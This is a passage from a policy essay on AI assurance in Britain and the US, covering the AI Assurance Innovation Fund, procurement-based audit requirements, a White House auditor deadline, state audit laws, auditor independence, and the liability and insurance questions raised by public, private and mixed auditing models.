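The £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund is meant to pay for new methods, and the government planned to open the first round of applications in spring 2026. But in January it announced £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, which *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) calls "a central pillar" of the fund. If that money came out of the £11 million, only about £500,000 would be left for everyone else, roughly what an earlier government competition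 on AI fairness gave to four teams. In July, the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still listed the full £11 million for research, pilots and prototypes, so the split is unclear.

The centre may still be the best use of the money, because Britain has lacked a public body that turns research into tests others can run, and the centre could become one. It will also bring together AISI, regulators and companies. But the OECD says the fund focuses on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy, which do not include social housing, so ministers would probably have to ask the centre specifically for a test that a housing agency could use.

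Procurement could produce results sooner. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set assurance requirements for critical infrastructure, and that UKAS certify firms able to meet them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to demand audits before buying AI for health or defence, and to specify the level of audit, the risks it covers and the auditor's credentials. A purchase contract can set a requirement, an expiry date and a remedy without a new law. A single hospital has little bargaining power with a frontier developer, so the health service would do better to set the terms centrally. AISI could advise on those terms, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen its remit to give it a larger role in the assurance market.

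### The new demand for auditors

American companies will need auditors before Britain has certified any. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, so missing it would be more likely to harm a company's relations with the administration than to bring a legal penalty.

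State laws take longer but bind developers more firmly. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reported that both Illinois and New York were considering annual outside audits. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires safety frameworks and incident reports, as California's already does.

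Auditors also need standards to audit against. Brundage and colleagues note that existing laws generally require a company to have a safety policy but say little about what it must contain. An auditor may then be able to confirm only that the company followed its own rules, so a careless company with lax rules could pass while a cautious one with stricter rules fails. Public bodies could correct this by setting minimum requirements, and the White House's January standards will be an early test of whether they do.

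The shortage of people may be harder to solve. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating frontier AI. They suggest training academics to do some of the work. Until then, private auditors will probably recruit from AISI and CAISSI, so their hiring could weaken public testing before it strengthens assurance as a whole.

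### Public, private or mixed?

| | Public testers | Private auditors | Private auditors under public oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Taxpayers pay | Developers pay | Developers pay for audits, taxpayers for oversight and reference tests |
| Expertise | Classified knowledge, but lower salaries | Higher salaries and broader skills, but little classified knowledge | Public testers can handle the classified work |
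| Conflict of interest | Dependence on ministers and voluntary access | Dependence on clients' fees | An overseer can punish weak audits, but may itself be captured |
| Liability | AISI gives no warranty | A client or buyer may be able to sue, depending on the contract and the law | The law can set duties and limits |

A level 2 audit of each of the six companies in the accord would cost at least $6 million, more than half of CAISSI's annual budget. The companies can easily afford that, so it makes sense for them to pay. But a company that pays its auditor could also choose a lenient one.

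Other professions often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited only the six companies would exceed that limit, because each would provide about 17% of its fees even if they all paid the same amount. Auditors could reduce each client's share by taking on other work. Governments could also charge developers a levy and have a public body appoint the auditors, which would weaken the link between the fee and the result. Brundage and colleagues do not settle on a payment model, but they want the industry to find alternatives before it grows much larger.

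Public institutes and private auditors cannot replace each other's expertise. A private firm can combine accountants, security testers and lawyers in one audit, but it will rarely have classified knowledge about attackers. The mixed model therefore looks best if public institutes keep the tests that need classified knowledge and private auditors examine companies' records and everyday products. An independent body would also have to inspect the auditors' work and be able to revoke their credentials. Brundage and colleagues give the example of the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies, which was created after the Enron scandal.

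Liability is the least developed part of all three models. A hospital that relied on an AISI result could not expect compensation if the result proved wrong. It might have a claim against a private auditor, but a small audit firm could not cover the harm from a widely used model. Fear of such claims might also lead auditors to refuse the riskiest systems, which most need checking. Bommasani and colleagues support legal protection for outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues also support it, provided that the auditor has followed good practice and the law still holds at least one of the developer and the auditor responsible.

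Insurance could be part of the remedy, since an insurer that offers better terms for an audited model loses money if the audit is wrong. According to techUK, insurers already consider assurance when deciding what to cover. But some are also moving to exclude harm from AI, so a hospital should check its policy before assuming that an audit has reduced its financial risk.
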